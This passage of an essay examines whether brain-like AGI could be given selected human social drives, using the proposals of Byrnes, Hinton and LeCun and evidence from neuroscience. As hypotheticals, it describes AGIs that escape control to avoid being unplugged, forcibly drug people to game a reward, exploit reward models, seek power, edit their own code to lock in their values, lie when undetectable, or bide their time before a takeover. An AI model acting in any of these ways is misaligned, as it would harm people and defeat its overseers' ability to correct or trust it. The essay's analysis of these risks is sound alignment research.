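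Alternatively, the designers could let the AGI watch many people, look inside it for the concepts it had formed of human emotions, and label those concepts by hand. Byrnes leans towards this option, but it would benefit from a detailed theory of human emotions that does not exist yet. If the designers kept updating the labels as the AGI learned, the AGI would eventually meet situations, such as those created by new technology, in which the labels no longer matched what the designers meant. If they stopped, the AGI's concepts would keep changing and the old labels would lose their meaning.

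Compassion and spite may be relatively easy to separate, but Byrnes warns that other kind and unkind drives could turn out to be "profoundly inextricable". Approval Reward shows how this might happen, since it leads people both to help their friends and to flatter them. There is no separate flattery drive to switch off, so removing the flattery would mean changing what the AGI learned from the reward.

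People who are hardly ever spiteful may still have a setting that can reach "enemy". They may have had little reason to hate anyone, or have learned not to act on hatred.

### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Two of the best-known AI researchers have also suggested giving machines a few human instincts, without explaining how a brain produces them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025 that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*.

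Hinton expects superintelligent AI to have a strong desire to survive and to gain more control. He therefore thinks attempts to keep it permanently subservient will fail (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He can think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2025).

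Hinton would keep one human motive, care for someone weaker who depends on you, and rely on it to outweigh the AI's desire for control. His proposal doesn't specify which of a mother's other motives the AI should have. A commentary in illuminem objects that maternal behaviour in nature is "not just kindness". For instance, mother rats attack intruders, and ewes butt away lambs that are not their own.

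A baby controls its mother mainly by crying, which in Byrnes's terms works through Sympathy Reward. A good mother responds to her baby's distress but overrules many of its wishes, such as its wish to play with scissors. An AI that treated adults this way might keep them safe and comfortable but give them no say in their own lives, which is a milder form of the problem with sympathy alone. Human mothers gradually give up this authority as their children grow up, but people might never catch up with a superintelligent AI.

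Byrnes doubts that love requires a separate solution. In the 2026 *Notes*, he says some talk of AGIs needing to love humanity may be "just sentimental nonsense". To the extent that they do need to, he thinks much the same engineering principles underlie love, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If so, anyone who wanted to build Hinton's AI mother would first have to solve the problem Byrnes is working on.

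The mother of a small baby is the obvious human model for the instinct that Hinton describes, but no human mother has had only that instinct. Her other motives limit how she acts on it. She gets tired, wants her friends' respect and loves other people, some of whom would intervene if she treated the child badly.

### LeCun's empathy and submission

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years" (quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*). LeCun wants to build AI systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, and only within built-in guardrails. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, alongside many simpler ones, such as a rule against running people over. His 2026 lecture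 slides still take this approach.

LeCun and Hinton disagree about obedience, although TechSpot presents LeCun as agreeing with Hinton. LeCun makes submission a main safeguard, whereas Hinton thinks it cannot last. LeCun also has a fair but limited counterexample to Hinton's claim about mothers and babies. In a tweet quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he pointed out that political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are. The counterexample is limited because advisers are only a little smarter than their leaders, and most of them depend on their salaries.

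LeCun's earlier position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", lists possible drives in more detail. A fixed module would make the AI feel good when it saw joy in nearby humans or received their praise, and bad when they were in pain. In Byrnes's terms, the responses to joy and pain are Sympathy Reward, and the response to praise is Approval Reward. The list contains nothing like spite, so an AI with these drives would closely resemble an AGI with the friend-or-enemy setting fixed at "friend". The list also includes hunger, pain and curiosity, which Byrnes thinks could each give the AI a reason to escape human control. For example, an AI that "hungers" for electricity would have a more secure supply if nobody else could unplug it.

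The paper does not explain how to program these drives. Byrnes guesses at a method in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. People would watch video from a robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human was joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a neural network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and use it as part of the robot's reward.

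Byrnes imagines the robot strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it for more. The network might give this the top score for joy, praise and company, and zero for pain. The robot could also make films with odd visual textures that happened to make the network give very high scores by mistake. Byrnes admits that LeCun may have had something else in mind, but any other method would need its own way to recognise joy and pain correctly in situations that nobody had rated.

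The guardrails in LeCun's 2025 reply might have one advantage over rewards. An AI can trade one reward against another, as in the calculation about the ten-times-stronger drug, but if a guardrail rules out forced drugging, no amount of pleasure can justify it. This works only if the AI correctly recognises what counts as force. The guardrails could also conflict. If someone ordered the AI to hurt a third person, for example, it would have to obey under the submission guardrail but refuse under the empathy guardrail, so the designers would have to decide which took priority.

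LeCun's design would keep compassion, obedience and the enjoyment of praise, and drop spite and the wish to dominate. The closest human equivalent might be a devoted, kind-hearted servant, but servants can usually resign, and they obey partly because they need the money or fear the consequences of refusing. Rats submit by rolling onto their backs when another rat threatens them. An AI with this design could obey people much less capable than itself without being paid or afraid.

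## What people who lack one common trait show

Hinton's and LeCun's proposals depend on keeping some human instincts while leaving out others. Nobody can try this on a brain-like AGI yet, but mutations, diseases and injuries have deprived a few people of a trait that almost everyone has, and experimenters have disabled parts of animals' brains. In each case we can ask whether their other traits stayed the same.

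Most of the human studies involve fewer than 20 patients, and some involve one or two. As with savants, a single case can refute the claim that two traits always go together, but it cannot show how common a result is, or whether an odd habit comes from the missing part or from the rest of that person's life.

### Fear without an amygdala

S.M. is a woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, an extremely rare condition that severely damaged the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Her intelligence, memory and language were normal. When she was 44, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her (*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, 2011).

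S.M. had told researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders. But in an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes and asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous ones. Someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10, and said she was overcome with curiosity. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark and poked one of the "monsters" in the head, which frightened the actor. Ten scary film clips did not scare her, but other clips made her laugh or shout in disgust.

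She also kept an electronic diary for three months, rating how strongly she felt each of 50 emotions at random moments. Across 156 entries, six words stayed at the bottom of the scale: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that her deficit is mostly confined to fear, since she reported every other basic emotion. The absence of guilt and shame makes the deficit look less confined to fear. Perhaps these emotions depend partly on fear of how other people will react, or perhaps she had nothing to feel guilty about in those months. No healthy people kept the same diary, so it is hard to tell.

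Losing fear did not make S.M. ruthless. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* points out that people with amygdala damage fail many of the same fear tests as people with psychopathy. But S.M. has never been convicted of a crime, and she has been the victim of several, including hold-ups at knifepoint and gunpoint. She lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, but she is also bad at noticing threats and learning to avoid them. She knew that most people would find the films she was shown frightening, so she understood fear well enough to predict it in others, but she lacked the caution that normally comes with that understanding. An AGI without fear might likewise describe a risk accurately and take it anyway, especially if it had a strong drive for curiosity.

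S.M. can still feel terror in one situation. Feinstein and another team asked her and two other women with amygdala damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three panicked, gasping and trying to tear off their masks, and described the feeling as completely new. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), S.M. had not felt terror since she developed the disease in adolescence. None of the three was afraid beforehand, whereas many healthy participants started sweating before they inhaled the gas.

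All three patients with amygdala damage panicked, but only three of the 12 healthy participants did, which led the researchers to suggest that a working amygdala may normally suppress panic. The evidence is thin. If amygdala damage made no difference, the chance that all three patients would be among the six people who panicked is 20 in 455, or about 4%.

Feinstein and colleagues explain that S.M. lacks fear because her amygdala no longer links her cortex, which can still represent a snake, to her brainstem and hypothalamus, which can still produce the bodily state of fear. Carbon dioxide acts from inside the body and can trigger panic without the amygdala. In Byrnes's terms, S.M. would have kept the innate fear circuits of her Steering Subsystem but lost the learned predictors that connect them to the outside world. An AGI built without any fear circuits would differ from S.M. because nothing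 could make it panic.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees about what S.M. lost. In the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*, she argues that people do not need an amygdala to feel or recognise fear. On this view, the amygdala helps people learn about threats and rewards, and directs their attention to things such as the whites of someone's widened eyes. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* adds that half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. If Barrett is right, S.M.'s case is better evidence of what happens when a mind stops noticing certain signals than of what happens when it loses an emotion.

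### People who have never felt pain

S.M. felt fear as a child, but some people are born unable to feel pain. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) traced the condition in three families from northern Pakistan to mutations in one gene. The gene encodes a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need to send signals. The six affected people could feel touch, warmth and pressure and seemed otherwise healthy, but all had bitten and injured their lips or tongues. The research began with a boy who walked on burning coals as a street performer. He died after jumping off a roof, before the researchers could examine him.

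Weiss, Pyrski and colleagues (2011), in *Loss-of-function mutations in sodium channel Nav1.7 cause anosmia*, tested three people who feel no pain because of mutations in the gene for this channel. None of them could smell anything, because nerves in the nose use the same channel. Until then, the loss of pain had seemed to leave the other senses intact. Software would have no reason to share this side effect, but in the other cases in this section, too, a trait may look intact only because nobody has tested it.

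People who have never felt pain also help test an idea from Byrnes's theory of social instincts. If the brain learns to recognise a feeling in others from its own experience of that feeling, these people should struggle to recognise pain in others. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested 12 such patients. The patients judged how painful various imaginary injuries would be about as well as other people did, and were about as likely to see pain in faces. But when they watched videos of accidents in which the victim's face and voice showed no sign of pain, they rated the accidents as less painful than other people did and found them less upsetting.

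The patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings. The healthy participants, who could presumably rely on memories of being hurt, showed no such relationship. In a follow-up brain-imaging study of 13 patients, *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009), Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron found normal responses to other people's pain in the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which in most people also respond to their own pain.

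So people can come to care about a kind of suffering they have never experienced, though they may miss it when nobody winces or cries out. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an AGI to recognise feelings it does not have. But the patients had known grief, fear and disappointment, and had grown up among people who showed when they were hurt. In Byrnes's terms, a general sense of displeasure may have been enough to produce Sympathy Reward. An AGI that had never found anything unpleasant would not have that sense to draw on. The studies also had only a dozen or so patients, so they could have missed smaller differences.

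### Unusual friendliness and unusual generosity

People with Williams syndrome are missing a stretch of chromosome 7 that contains about 26 genes. They are typically warm, talkative and eager to approach strangers. Most also have an intellectual disability, have great difficulty with spatial tasks such as copying a pattern, and worry a lot about things other than people. Many want friends but have trouble keeping them, and their trust makes them easy to exploit.

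In *Neural correlates of genetically abnormal social cognition in Williams syndrome* (2005), Meyer-Lindenberg, Hariri and colleagues scanned 13 people with the syndrome who had normal intelligence, so that intellectual disability could not explain the results. Their amygdalas responded less than other people's to threatening faces, but more to threatening scenes without people. Fear of strangers and fear of other dangers therefore seem at least partly separate.

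People with Williams syndrome are missing many genes, so the syndrome can't show what would happen if a designer changed sociability alone. It does show that strongly wanting to be with people doesn't give someone the skills to get on with them. An AGI with its friend-or-enemy setting fixed at "friend" might have a similar weakness, unless it learned from experience whom to trust.

Some people are at the opposite extreme from psychopathy. *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (Marsh, Stoycos and colleagues, 2014) compared 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 20 who had not. The donors' right amygdalas were larger on average and responded more strongly to frightened faces. Researchers had previously found smaller amygdalas and weaker responses to frightened faces in people with psychopathy.

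*Psychopathy to Altruism* (2018) proposes a single scale from callous psychopaths to extreme altruists. Such a scale would suit an AGI designer, who could then just increase compassion. But if the amygdala determines where people fall on the scale, S.M. is an exception, because her amygdala damage has not made her callous. The brain scans also can't show whether a larger amygdala makes people generous.

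Kidney donors otherwise live fairly ordinary lives, but this is limited evidence that strong compassion for strangers has no bad side effects, because hospitals assess would-be donors' mental and physical health before accepting them. If intense compassion sometimes came with serious problems, hospitals would have rejected many of the people affected, and Marsh would never have scanned them. A designer who strengthened Sympathy Reward would have no such filter, and might produce combinations of traits that hospitals would have screened out.

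### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. Partners huddle together, attack strangers and raise their pups jointly. For decades, experiments suggested that voles needed the hormone oxytocin to form these bonds. Giving them oxytocin made them bond without mating, and drugs that blocked its receptor prevented bonding.

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. They housed each animal with a normal vole of the opposite sex for a week, then let it choose between its partner and a stranger. Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their partners than with strangers, much as normal voles did. Most also attacked strangers more often than partners,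 though males from one line showed no clear difference.

They were attentive parents too. Mothers without the receptor raised fewer and lighter pups, probably because they released less milk, but many of the pups survived. Mouse mothers without the receptor cannot release milk at all, and their whole litters die within a day.

Berendzen and colleagues offer several explanations for the conflict with the drug experiments. The drugs may have affected other receptors. Oxytocin can also act through a receptor for vasopressin, a closely related hormone. Or, because the edited voles had lacked the oxytocin receptor all their lives, other pathways may have developed to compensate. The researchers found no signs of this, such as higher production of oxytocin or vasopressin, but they could not rule out subtler changes.

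Later experiments showed that the edited voles were less normal than they had seemed. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, tested them after less time with their partners. Normal females preferred their partners after six hours together, and normal males after five days, but voles without the receptor did not. Females without it did so after a day, and males after a week. Even then, the females were friendlier than normal towards unfamiliar males when their partners were absent. Some of the groups had as few as eight animals, and the journal's assessment called for larger samples.

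Friendships between female prairie voles suffered more. Females without the oxytocin receptor struggled to form them, according to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*. Those that did were no keener to spend time with their friends than with strangers, and soon lost track of them in a group. Annaliese Beery, who led the work, thinks oxytocin matters for particular relationships rather than for sociability in general.

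A test of pair bonding after one week would have missed all of this. Developers who left out a social drive might make the same mistake if they checked only whether their AGI eventually treated its main users well. The AGI could still be slow to become attached to those users, or fail to form other attachments.

### Switching cells off and killing them

The voles lacked the receptor from the start. Experiments on mice allow a closer comparison between temporary and permanent loss. In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) studied female mice that had spent three days alone. When one of these mice meets another female, it sniffs and follows her more than usual and often mounts her, and the pair make more ultrasonic calls. Zhao and colleagues labelled the hypothalamic neurons that were active during these meetings.

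When Zhao and colleagues silenced the neurons for a single session, the mice did less mounting, investigating and calling. When they killed the neurons in other mice, only mounting declined. They suggest that other circuits had taken over. Alternatively, the sudden silencing may have disturbed regions that the neurons connect to. Similarly, rats fail at a learned reaching movement when experimenters temporarily silence their motor cortex, but can still do it after losing that region permanently. However, when Zhao and colleagues switched the labelled neurons on, eight of nine mice called to their companions, so these cells seem to have a direct role.

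If other circuits can take over, a developer who temporarily disabled one drive in a finished AGI could overestimate how much the AGI depended on it. If the developer removed the drive permanently, much of the unwanted behaviour might come back after further learning.

Other recent work shows that separate brain circuits can handle different parts of a single need. A December 2025 review, *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs*, presents company as a basic need that the brain regulates in the same general way as food, water and sleep. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), mice sought more contact the longer they had been isolated, up to five days. One group of hypothalamic neurons was active while they were alone, and another became active at reunion. Stimulating the first group made mice seek company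 even if they already lived with others. The stimulation was also unpleasant, since the mice avoided the place where it happened.

The "isolation" neurons send branches to several regions, and Liu and colleagues stimulated two of them separately. Stimulating one branch made mice avoid the place where it happened, but did not change their appetite or their interest in company. Stimulating the other made them eat less, but did not make them avoid the place or become more sociable. So the distress and the loss of appetite that come with loneliness can each occur without the other, and without any extra desire for company. This gives some reason to think a designer could build a wish for company without the misery. But the stimulation was brief and the mice's brains had developed normally. A mouse that had never found isolation unpleasant might not have learned to value company.

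### Why the age of the loss matters

Some of the strongest evidence about early loss comes from two people with damage to the prefrontal cortex. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes a 20-year-old woman run over by a vehicle at 15 months and a 23-year-old man who had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes, with siblings who behaved normally. Yet both lied, stole and attacked people, showed no remorse, and did not improve when punished. In a card game, they failed to learn to avoid the packs that paid well at first but lost money in the long run.

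Adults with similar damage can also become irresponsible and insensitive. The best-known case is Phineas Gage, whose personality changed after an iron bar went through his skull. According to *Understanding Emotions*, the worst damage was to his left ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region important for making decisions and regulating emotion. But people injured as adults usually still know the social rules and can reason about moral problems. The two people injured as infants reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the early damage had stopped them from acquiring moral knowledge, as well as from using it.

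These are only two cases, and both people might have become antisocial for other reasons. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found a similar contrast in a larger group. Patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged while they were growing up were more willing than other people to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. Patients injured as adults rejected such actions as readily as healthy people did.

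Early brain damage is sometimes less harmful than the same damage in adulthood. Young children who lose much of the brain's left half usually learn to talk, whereas adults with the same loss may never recover their speech. A young brain has more time and flexibility to find another way to do something, but it also has more left to learn and may need the missing part to learn it.

The age at which a loss occurs can even reverse its effect. S.M. lost her fear of outside threats after amygdala damage in adolescence, but *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* describes monkeys that grimaced and screamed more than other monkeys in social encounters after amygdala damage at two weeks old. The comparison is loose because the species and situations also differ.

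Liu and colleagues' experiments on touch provide a closer comparison. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider became as eager for company as mice kept completely alone, so touch appears to be how mice know they have company. Running through a cloth-lined tunnel 30 times partly satisfied them. When the researchers dulled normal mice's sense of touch just before a reunion, the mice took longer to get enough contact. But mice whose genes had destroyed some of their touch-sensing neurons sought less contact after isolation than normal mice did. Someone who knew only the result of dulling touch might have expected these mice to be constantly lonely. The two methods did not affect exactly the same neurons, so timing may not fully explain the different results.

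### An AGI designed without a part from the start

If designers left a drive out of a brain-like AGI before training, the closest comparisons would be the edited voles, the two people injured as infants, and people who have never felt pain. S.M. would be a poorer guide, because she had years of ordinary fear to learn from before she lost it. An AGI that had finished learning before its developers switched a drive off would also be a poorer guide, since it could keep habits and concepts it would never have formed without the drive.

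The three closest comparisons had very different outcomes. One explanation is that the outcome depends on whether anything else can teach what the missing part would have taught. People without pain can learn about pain from others' faces and from their own unhappiness, and voles without the oxytocin receptor may rely on other hormones. The two people injured as infants had parents who taught them right from wrong, but they probably lacked the brain machinery that turns praise and punishment into lasting concern. This conjecture is based on a handful of cases, and nobody has tested it on artificial systems.

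If it is correct, designers should worry most about removing parts that supply training signals for many later lessons, such as Approval Reward, from which Byrnes thinks pride grows. An AGI that never had Approval Reward might know all the norms without caring about any of them. Designers also should not count on backups like those that seem to have helped the voles. Animals have evolved several overlapping mechanisms for important behaviour, but engineers who copied only the parts they understood would probably include few backups.

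An AGI could also compensate for a missing trait in ways its designers don't want. If they leave out the human drive for power, the AGI might still learn to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, including inventing a better solar cell. It would then behave like an ambitious person without having the drive behind that person's ambition.

Developers could test for these effects by training three small systems: one with a drive throughout, one without it from the start, and one that loses it after training. If the last two behaved alike, removing the drive from a finished system would be a reasonable guide to the effects of leaving it out from the start. The mouse and human evidence suggests that the two would often behave differently.

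## Human instincts in a life no human has led

An AGI with a perfect copy of every human instinct could still behave in ways that no person does, because it would live in conditions that no person has lived in. The human liking for sugar, for example, helped our ancestors choose ripe fruit, but now that shops sell sweet food cheaply all year round, it leads many people to eat far more than is good for them. The instinct has probably hardly changed, but someone who had studied it only in hunter-gatherers would have had little reason to predict soft drinks.

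In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes similarly argues that human social instincts have only ever operated in people who grew up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so we can't assume that the same drives would produce the same behaviour in an AGI. A mind's circumstances should therefore count as part of its combination of traits. A person who is kind to neighbours has shown kindness towards people of roughly equal power. A mind with the same drives is a new combination if it thinks a thousand times faster than its neighbours and none of them can punish it.

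### A loving family without the right drives

Alan Turing suggested building a child-like program and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. The idea still has supporters. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) expresses doubt that people can contain a developing AGI through control, and recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting" based on love, reason and respect.

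Byrnes thinks that good parenting would achieve little without the right innate drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes from birth, and some of the animals have badly mauled the people who raised them. Something with no drives at all, such as a rock, would not acquire human values from a loving home either. Yudkowsky argued that children respond to kind but firm parents because evolution gave them that response. Programmers would have to write the same response into an AI, and would probably find it easier to write unconditional kindness. A happy childhood would not change the goal of an AI that wanted only to make paperclips.

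*Formal Raising* (2026) points out that Turing listed the mind's initial state as a contributor to the adult mind, separate from education and other experience.

Chimpanzees raised in human homes show that upbringing can have lasting effects without producing the result the family wanted. One, Lucy, learned to dress herself, eat with cutlery and use 140 signs from American Sign Language. Freeman and Ross (2014) write in *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees* that owners raise many pet chimpanzees much like human children until the animals become too large and dangerous to keep.

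A human childhood seems to have made some captive chimpanzees worse at living with other chimpanzees without making them safe to live with people. Freeman and Ross watched 60 chimpanzees in zoos and sanctuaries, 36 of them former pets or performers, for a total of 1,385 hours. The six that had spent their first four years mainly with humans groomed other chimpanzees 2.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those that had grown up mainly with their own species. The groups did not differ in aggression, though the observers saw hardly any fighting in either. Some of the damage may be reversible, since *Behavioural Development of Three Former Pet Chimpanzees a Decade after Arrival* reports that three former pets groomed more and quarrelled less after about ten years in a sanctuary.

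Chimpanzees differ from people in much more than their drives. Wolves and dogs make a cleaner comparison because they are so closely related that they can interbreed. In *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs*, Ujfalussy, Virányi and colleagues (2020) tested 16 wolf pups and 11 dog pups hand-raised in similar ways, and 12 dog pups raised by their mothers. The wolves came when called about as readily as the dogs until they were around four months old. But when an experimenter tried to take back a paper ball, four of the wolves became aggressive and none of the dogs did. If wolves and dogs were equally likely to react this way, there would be about a 2% chance that all four aggressive pups were wolves.

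The dogs raised by their mothers behaved much like those raised by hand, so in these tests being a dog mattered more than upbringing. But the sample was small, and dogs and wolves may develop at different speeds.

The two species may also learn different things from the same home. *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity* reports that 16-week-old dog pups greeted the person who had raised them differently from a stranger, but wolf pups of that age did not. A later study found that wolves did make this distinction at three to seven weeks old, so they may form an attachment and then lose it. Ujfalussy and colleagues note that animals with different predispositions can learn different things from the same surroundings. Similarly, an AGI with no particular interest in human faces might learn little even from a devoted family.

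### Human drives without a human childhood

The reverse case, human drives without a normal upbringing, occurred in Romania's state orphanages in the 1980s, where infants received so little care and stimulation that researchers describe the conditions as extreme deprivation. After the regime fell in 1989, British families adopted some of the children, and the English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of them. Most had entered an orphanage in their first few months, and virtually none left before 1989, so the length of their stay depended mainly on when they were born rather than on which children seemed healthiest. *Do natural experiments have an important future* therefore treats the adoptions as close to an experiment.

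Children who had spent less than six months in an orphanage had no more difficulties than children adopted within Britain, according to *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*. Those who had stayed longer were more likely to have autistic features, problems with attention and indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, describe the autistic features as remarkably persistent into young adulthood, even though most adoptive families were well off and functioned well.

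In a randomised trial in Bucharest, researchers drew names from a hat to decide which of 136 children living in institutions, aged 22 months on average, would go to trained foster families (*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*). *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that, at age 12, the children who had not been chosen were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off for callous and unemotional traits. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on the full scale, so the effect may be confined to a few severely affected children. Among boys, foster care seemed to help because the foster parents responded when the child was distressed, not because they were warm.

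These children presumably had ordinary human instincts, so the instincts alone did not guarantee ordinary social behaviour. But the orphanages deprived them of nearly everything at once, so AGI designers can't learn from the Romanian studies which parts of a childhood an AGI could do without.

### Installing the drives, then raising the system

In 2017 David Jilk and colleagues proposed that researchers first work out human social drives and install them in a brain-like AGI, and that a loving human family then raise it. Byrnes thinks such an upbringing would probably work, but he doubts that it is necessary or practical, because an AGI might think much faster than its parents.

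Computer chips operate about 10 million times as fast as neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel, an AGI could think 1,000 times as fast as a person and get 20 years of experience in about a week. If its training also required 5,000 hours of conversation with people, those conversations would take 30 weeks nonstop. When a person raising the AGI paused for five seconds before answering, the wait would feel like 83 minutes to the AGI. The designers could slow the AGI down, but teams that didn't raise theirs in a human family would finish first.

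Byrnes mentions that ten copies of the AGI could each talk to a different person, and the programmers could then merge what the copies had learned. He would prefer to rely mainly on video, which can run at any speed. People tend to copy those they admire, and parents have little say in whom a teenager admires, but programmers could choose the AGI's role models by labeling the people in the videos. Byrnes doesn't know whether this would work, and he admits that he puts unusual weight on learning by watching. An AGI raised on video might also resemble the Romanian orphans in an important way, because nobody in a video responds to the viewer's distress.

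Whatever childhood the designers choose, its influence might fade. Adults who move to a distant city often drop the habits their parents taught them and adopt ones that suit them better. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning, so Byrnes suggests assuming at first that its long-run behaviour will depend on its drives and the real world, not its childhood. But he adds that childhood could still have lasting effects. People from very different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, perhaps because nobody lives long enough to try all the alternatives. An AGI might also take irreversible actions early on, or edit its own code to preserve the desires it had at the time.

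Some researchers want to preserve early lessons deliberately. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a neural network learns to care, and after training its own reward can no longer change that disposition. But Byrnes warns that fixed values can become brittle when technology and understanding change radically, and that they rule out moral growth. Fixing the values of 1700, for example, would have preserved the acceptance of slavery.

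### Who counts as a person

Compassion can protect people only if the AGI recognises them as people. In humans, the brainstem's innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria. People disagree about many cases in between, such as flies.

Byrnes describes two ways an AGI could get this "moral circle" wrong. If it left humans out, it might care as little about them as most people do about bacteria. If it included teddy bears, it might spend on their welfare resources that would have done some good elsewhere.

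An AGI could fail to recognise humans because it met them under unusual conditions. It would have no skin, so it would never feel a hug. If it dealt with people mainly through spreadsheets and written orders, it would rarely see a face. And if it thought 1,000 times as fast as a person, a one-second smile would seem to last almost 17 minutes, and a person walking across a room would look motionless. A detector that processed ordinary video in real time would still recognise the walk. But the AGI's learned sense of what is alive might develop around things that moved at its own speed, such as other AGIs.

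The same uncertainty arises if developers train many AGIs together in a simulated world. The AGIs might develop social instincts towards each other, and Byrnes thinks nobody can predict whether they would treat humans as friends, outsiders or objects. Another researcher replied that realistic simulated humans should solve this, since people readily see minds in animals and even in lifeless things. This is a reasonable hope, but people who see a mind in a pet dog may not see one in a pig on a factory farm.

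Detectors that accept too much could be just as dangerous. Machines can now produce convincing faces and voices in any quantity. If an AGI gave equal weight to everything that smiled and talked, and somebody ran 80 billion animated characters, the eight billion real humans would get about 9% of its concern. The AGI might even prefer the characters, because it could make them look happy with almost no effort. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, gives a similar example of an agent that values fluffy bunnies and decides that simulating them is easier than looking after real ones.

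Human moral circles also change with learning. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because all their friends do. Herd and colleagues imagine a person who decides that "pets" should include cows and so begins to protect them. The same kind of learning could also exclude people, and Byrnes thinks people can unconsciously decide to shut out someone who is suffering.

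Byrnes also speculates that whole cultures have changed in what they see as alive. He suggests that before about 1300 BC, realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the Near East, who fed them, dressed them and took them to visit other statues. Over the next five centuries, people gradually came to see images as lifeless. He offers no strong evidence for this theory, but if it is right, people with the same innate detectors have differed greatly in what they saw as alive.

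Programmers would have one advantage over parents, because they could test and adjust the detectors directly. Ordinary machine learning can already recognise faces and speech. Byrnes would tune an AGI to care about people and not animals, and rely on people to want animals treated well. He says most people want this when it requires no sacrifice from them, so animals would have little protection when it does.

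### Honesty when nobody can find out

Even an AGI that recognised people and had human drives might behave well only while people could hold it to account. In the *Notes*, Byrnes presents both sides as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist argues that Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame each other, but could not restrain an AGI far more powerful than they are. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. That image comes to mind only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A powerful enough AGI could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, and imagining getting caught in those lies would make no sense.

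The argument can be put as a simple rule. Suppose that a lie brings a gain g, that getting caught costs L, and that the probability of getting caught is c. Someone who cares only about these things lies whenever

g > cL

Suppose a person decides whether to lie by weighing the gain against the risk of getting caught. If getting caught would lose them 100 times what the lie would gain, they stay honest as long as the chance of getting caught is above 1%. An AGI that decided the same way but could reduce that chance to one in a million would lie.

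The optimist replies that the rule leaves out pride. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he will happily annoy someone by disagreeing in public if he is confident he is right. If he were mainly afraid of disapproval, he would do the opposite. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that failing at this bothers him even in private. Pride adds a penalty k that does not depend on c, so the rule becomes g > cL + k, and an agent can stay honest even when c is zero.

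The pessimist doubts k would stay the same for long. People become unstable without social contact, which suggests that pride needs occasional contact with real people who might disapprove. The optimist suggests finding out why humans need this and adjusting the parameter responsible. Byrnes sides with the optimist, but only for certain designs.

He also warns against relying on an AGI's caution, because a ruthless AGI that was afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan. One reader disagreed, arguing that a sufficiently risk-averse AGI would almost never attempt a takeover, whatever its values, because it would prefer a small, guaranteed payment.

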